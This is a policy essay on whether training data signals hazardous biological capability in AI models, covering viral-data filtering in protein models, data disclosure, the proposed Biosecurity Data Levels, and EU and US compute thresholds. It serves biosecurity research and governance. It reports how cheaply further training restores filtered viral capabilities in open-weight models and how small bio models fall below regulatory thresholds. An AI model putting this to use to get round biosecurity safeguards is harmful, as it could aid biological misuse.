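Inferring that a model is dangerous because its training data is hazardous requires the data to be nearly sufficient for the capability. Maiwald and colleagues found a counterexample in the smallest protein models they tested, which had 8 million parameters. At that size, a model trained on viral proteins predicted the effects of viral mutations no better than one trained without them. A hazardous dataset is a good reason to test a model, but it isn't enough to predict the result.

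### Whether the capability needs particular data

There is good evidence that models need viral data to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. In both controlled comparisons, one on ESM3-open and the other by Maiwald and colleagues, models made substantially worse predictions without it. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also reports that biological models still struggle with viral mutations and with cases unlike their training data.

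Data that no one proposes to restrict can partly substitute for data that has been removed. Maiwald and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives, and trained it further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The average correlation between its predictions and measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On 16 other viral experiments, it closed 33 percent of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved when trained on the same measurements and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the viral sequences were still useful.

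*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts question whether leaving out pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. This doubt is hard to assess in general, since "hazardous capability" covers many abilities and leaving out data can weaken some more than others. In Maiwald and colleagues' two largest models, for example, removing viral data weakened predictions of how well a mutated viral protein functions more than predictions of its stability.

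### Whether anyone can identify the data in advance

The main argument against this premise comes from the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an expert assessment of AI and biological risk. Researchers can rarely determine which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. The report concludes that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent risky predictions while preserving related useful ones. A model that could predict increased virulence, for example, might use much of the same knowledge to predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main alternative is to exclude large parts of the data, which the National Academies consider impractical and likely to hinder research.

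This argument is strong for individual data points, since it is difficult to trace a language model's answers to specific documents. It is weaker for whole categories. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the model got worse mostly on those families, so a developer can weaken a protein model on one family without losing the rest. But vaccine researchers and attackers may both want predictions about that same family, and no one has shown that a filter can hinder the attackers without also hindering the researchers.

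Lists of dangerous organisms don't solve the problem either. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend assessing what a model can do instead of which pathogens it deals with. They quote an earlier criticism that pathogen lists are both too specific and too ambiguous for many of their uses. They also note that biotechnology increasingly uses parts of organisms to give other organisms new traits.

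Some people already make these judgements. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio says in its *2025 in Review* that it gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering pretraining data, and that the companies used them for several leading models. This shows that experts can write such lists, but not that the lists include everything a model would need.

### What outsiders can find out

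Developers of language models usually disclose how much data they used but not what was in it. *What Carries Forward?* checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, with a cutoff of 29 August 2026. The average release met 8.9 of the 24 criteria.

| Criterion | Releases that met it, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 37 |
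| Mix of subjects | 3 |
| Mix of languages | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 |

None of the 27 open-weight releases met the criterion for the mix of subjects, which is the one most relevant to risk. The criteria are strict, so a developer could partly describe the mix and still fail. The other 14 releases all gave enough information for others to reproduce the dataset.

Newer models don't necessarily come with better records. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. Meta's report on the first Llama model names each data source and its share, while Meta's later reports give only broad descriptions or shares by category.

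Training data records are easier to get for specialised biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that 46 percent of the models it surveyed share their training data. But it finds documented safeguards for only 1.4 percent of the biological models that aren't language models, compared with 95 percent of frontier language models.

Even a public record of a model's training data may be wrong or incomplete. The model card for ESM3-open, for example, seems to count proteins that only other models in its family trained on. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when a company or government keeps its model's data secret, outsiders can't easily judge what the model might be able to do.

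Examining a finished model may not reveal what data it was trained on. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) found that viral proteins were separated from cellular proteins in the internal representations of models trained on some viral data, but also in those of ESM3-open, which was trained on none. An auditor who found this separation could not tell from it whether the developer had included viruses. Testing performance is more informative, but a poor result could mean either that the data were missing or that the model was never good at the task.

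### Whether the gap stays open

A language model can often use information in its prompt to make up for gaps in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered some biology out of their models' training data, but the models answered questions on it well when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper. Many current products can search for such papers themselves.

The main problem with an open-weight protein model is that further training can restore what filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues restored the performance of their 3-billion-parameter filtered model with at most $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about 0.4 percent of the computation used to pretrain it. They price this at under 80 dollars. Larger models take more computation to restore, since the same recovery took at most $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations at 650 million parameters. The price excludes the cost of finding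 and preparing the sequences, but most of the relevant ones are public.

This premise fails for an open-weight model when the missing data are public and someone is willing to train the model on them. It is more reliable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer decides who may train it further and which tools it can use. It is also more reliable if the missing data are hard to obtain, which is the main reason some researchers want to control the data themselves.

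Inference is harder to rule out in either case, because the filtered models that researchers have tested so far were small and reasoned poorly.

### From a capability to harm

A model can have a worrying capability without adding much risk. The National Academies say their report assesses technical capability and is not a formal risk assessment, which would also have to consider intent and other factors. Their framework for a full assessment covers how usable a technology is, how well it would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and what defenders could do. An attacker would also have to physically produce the biological agent, which the National Academies call a significant bottleneck that AI design tools do not necessarily reduce.

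Their committee found that existing tools could design toxins, which would probably threaten people only on a local scale, but that no tool could design a virus from scratch. The second finding looks partly dated because researchers used Evo models to design bacteriophage genomes later in 2025, although those models had trained on many related phages.

Researchers also cannot convert a model's test scores into a probability of harm. Nobody knows whether the drop in performance caused by filtering would stop an attacker, slow one down or make no difference. Maiwald and colleagues say that benchmarks connecting such scores to biological risk do not yet exist for protein models. SecureBio calls the relation between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

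This uncertainty doesn't favour either side of the policy debate. Jassi Pannu, a health security researcher at Johns Hopkins, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI could do, so governments should try to prevent the worst cases even without knowing whether or when they will happen. That is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it doesn't show which data to restrict.

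### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Since anyone can add public data to an open-weight model, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling the data before developers get it. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI system could learn from each kind:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use the data |
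|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular use |
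| 4 | Changes that make viruses from families with pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer that holds the data. They would bring their code to it and take away only results that had passed a check. They could train a model there, but they couldn't export its raw parameters if the training data was highly hazardous.

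The proposal covers only newly created data, including data from researchers without government funding. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data. A committee would review their decisions within a guaranteed time, and the scientists could appeal. During a significant outbreak, governments would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

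The proposal would leave existing data public, so it would not prevent the kind of recovery that Maiwald and colleagues demonstrated with public sequences. It could still matter for laboratory measurements, which are much scarcer than sequences and take more work to produce. This is a central assumption for Bloomfield and colleagues, who think it is hard to tell how dangerous a virus is from its genome alone, so measurements that link its genes to its behaviour should be especially useful to a model.

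The evidence for this assumption is thin. The filtering results cited in the proposal, from ESM3 and Evo 2, concern sequences, while its strictest controls apply mainly to measurements. Maiwald and colleagues' later experiment is more relevant because it tested measurements. Their filtered model closed 63 percent of its original gap with non-viral protein measurements alone, and 82 percent when they added viral ones. On the 16 other experiments, the figures were 33 and 51 percent. Viral measurements helped, but the non-viral ones produced most of the improvement. The experiment tested only predictions about single proteins, while the proposal is mainly about the behaviour of whole viruses.

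Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They say the framework will need revision if large amounts of sequence data turn out to be enough for the dangerous capabilities too. They describe the levels as hypotheses to test and leave the proposed board to decide the exact virus families, kinds of data and quantities.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data, according to the same paper. Axios reported this as support for a framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as an endorsement of data controls in general. Their five levels are meant to help design such controls. Maiwald and Oliver Crook co-wrote both the proposal and the paper on the protein experiments, so the two papers are not independent.

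Controls on data can also work alongside controls on models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a companion plan from NTI that sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and recommends stricter checks on users of the higher-risk tools. Its example of a high-risk tool is a model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with functional data. NTI thus uses the dataset as one sign of risk but applies the controls to the finished tool.

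### Restricting data or watching it

The National Academies also think datasets can give early warning of new capabilities. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, depended on about 200,000 structures that biologists had already measured and collected in a public database. A new collection of that quality in another field could precede a new kind of model. Their report therefore recommends an "if-then" strategy. If researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, for example, the government should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence.

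Reviewers can be accurate enough to choose which datasets to monitor but not which to restrict. Wrongly flagging a dataset does much less harm when the flag leads to an evaluation than when it leads to a restriction. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new datasets would enable a hazardous capability, and reviewers flag nine of them along with 50 harmless ones. If each flag leads to an evaluation, 50 of the evaluations are unnecessary. If each flag leads to a restriction, researchers lose easy access to 50 harmless datasets.

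The argument for restriction is that monitoring may come too late. Once a dataset is on the open web, nobody can take it back from everyone who has downloaded it, even if an evaluation later finds a dangerous capability. In the invented example, nine dangerous datasets would be public by the time the warnings came. Bloomfield and colleagues address the concern about research by keeping their restrictions narrow and letting qualified scientists use the data. They add that common standards could improve the data available to legitimate researchers.

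The National Academies' report, published before this proposal, contains a partial answer. One precedent for secure data access is All of Us, a health research programme run by the US National Institutes of Health. Researchers analyse its data in a secure online workspace, and they may not use the data to train external AI models or take a model out of the workspace. The National Academies therefore think the programme may be a poor guide for governing biological data used to train AI, although it shows that an institution can control the whole process from data to user. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that large training runs might require special computing clusters, and want Congress to fund a secure platform.

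The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a difficult case for data controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic essay by a University of Virginia academic, suggests that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on how the virus enters cells and evades antibodies. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were already using such research before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposed exception for outbreaks would have required officials to decide that the threat was serious before anyone knew its scale. An automatic exception would avoid some of the delay, but it would release the data just when the biosecurity case for restricting it was strongest.

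The necessary scope of the controls is also unsettled. Jaime Yassif of NTI asks whether they could cover only data on human pathogens or would need to include broader biological data. Narrow controls do less harm to research but leave more related data for a model to learn from.

### Data and computation in law

The European Union's AI Act uses data as one of several criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of such models have extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose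 AI Obligations*, a law firm's summary, says these criteria include the size of the dataset, the number of parameters, the computation used for training and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

Point (b) of the annex covers dataset size and also mentions quality. Size is convenient for a regulator because most developers disclose it, but it is a weak indicator of any particular hazard, since a dataset of ten trillion tokens may or may not include virology.

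The Act deals with the content of datasets by requiring every provider of a general-purpose model, even an open-source one, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market before then have until August 2027. The Commission can enforce the duty with fines from 2 August 2026. The summaries should make sources easier to compare, but a summary that identifies a large web crawl doesn't show how many pages about a given virus remained after filtering.

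President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI based its reporting requirements on both computation and the kind of training data. Companies had to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if the models were trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also commissioned the National Academies' study and, as *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* notes, asked for an analysis of the security implications of training on government datasets, especially those on pathogens. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

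The lower threshold reflected the fact that a biological model can be the best in its field with far less computation than a leading language model uses. But the category was so broad that a model trained on plant genomes would have faced the same threshold as one trained on human viruses.

### A small model below every threshold

The largest models in Maiwald and colleagues' study had 3 billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took

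$$6ND = 6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}.$$

That is about 1/1,800 of the European threshold and 1/18 of the revoked American threshold for biological models. It would cost roughly $19,000 at the prices the researchers use for further training.

The European threshold would not apply to this model anyway, because it covers only general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models that meet these criteria are not general-purpose, and some that don't meet them are, but a model that only fills in amino acids cannot perform a wide enough range of tasks to qualify.

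Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which works out to about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 22 times the revoked American threshold. The order would therefore have covered Evo 2, whose developers left every virus that infects humans out of its training data, but missed a small protein model trained on such viruses. The threshold still has some use, because Evo 2 is the more powerful model and someone could train it further on the missing genomes. But computation alone doesn't show which of the two models was trained on human viruses.

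In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, filtered and unfiltered models of the same size used the same amount of computation, so a compute threshold would treat them identically. Yet at 3 billion parameters, removing viral data lowered the correlation with viral mutation effects by 0.124. A record of the training data alone would not distinguish the 8-million-parameter model from the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same unfiltered corpus, though their correlations differed by 0.196. A regulator would need to know both the data and the model's size to predict how well a model predicts viral mutation effects.

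Computation is also a poor guide to changes made after release, because a small amount of closely matched data can greatly change a narrow ability. The Commission generally treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. That rule does not apply to protein models, but restoring the missing viral ability in the 3-billion-parameter model took less than a fiftieth of that amount.

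### What a data record reveals about three kinds of model

The value of a data record depends on what kind of model it describes.

| Model | What a good record shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | The main sources and the amount of text from each | Which rare facts the model learned and how well it reasons with them |
| Filtered general model | Which subjects the developer tried to remove | How much the filter missed, and what the model can do with documents or search |
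| Small specialised model | Which organisms and kinds of measurement the data include | What the model learned from related data, and whether anyone has trained it further |

A record of training data is least informative for a large general model. Its corpus almost certainly contains something on every well-known scientific subject, so learning that it includes biology papers hardly changes what to expect of the model. Testing reveals much more. When SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the models scored above all of SecureBio's human experts on biological knowledge. Their results on tasks that required them to act were strong but less conclusive, a difference that a list of training sources could not have revealed.

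A general model may also run other software. *From capability uplift to capability governance* argues that regulators should look at what emerges from data, models and tools together, rather than examining each separately. A language model that can operate a specialised protein model can make predictions about proteins that its own training data would not have taught it to make, but the record of that data would not change.

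If a subject was filtered out of a general model's training data, the record of that data gives an auditor reason to expect the model to recall the subject less well. The auditor would also need to estimate what the filter missed and test the model with and without access to outside documents.

A record of training data is most useful for small specialised models, which compute thresholds are also most likely to miss. Such a model's data may come from a few databases with labels for each organism, so an auditor can check whether they include a virus family. If the training data of a protein model with a few billion parameters lacks retroviruses, Maiwald and colleagues' results give good reason to expect the model to make poor predictions about retroviral mutations. That expectation applies to the model as its developer released it. If the weights are open, less than a day of further training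 on eight graphics processors could make the expectation out of date.
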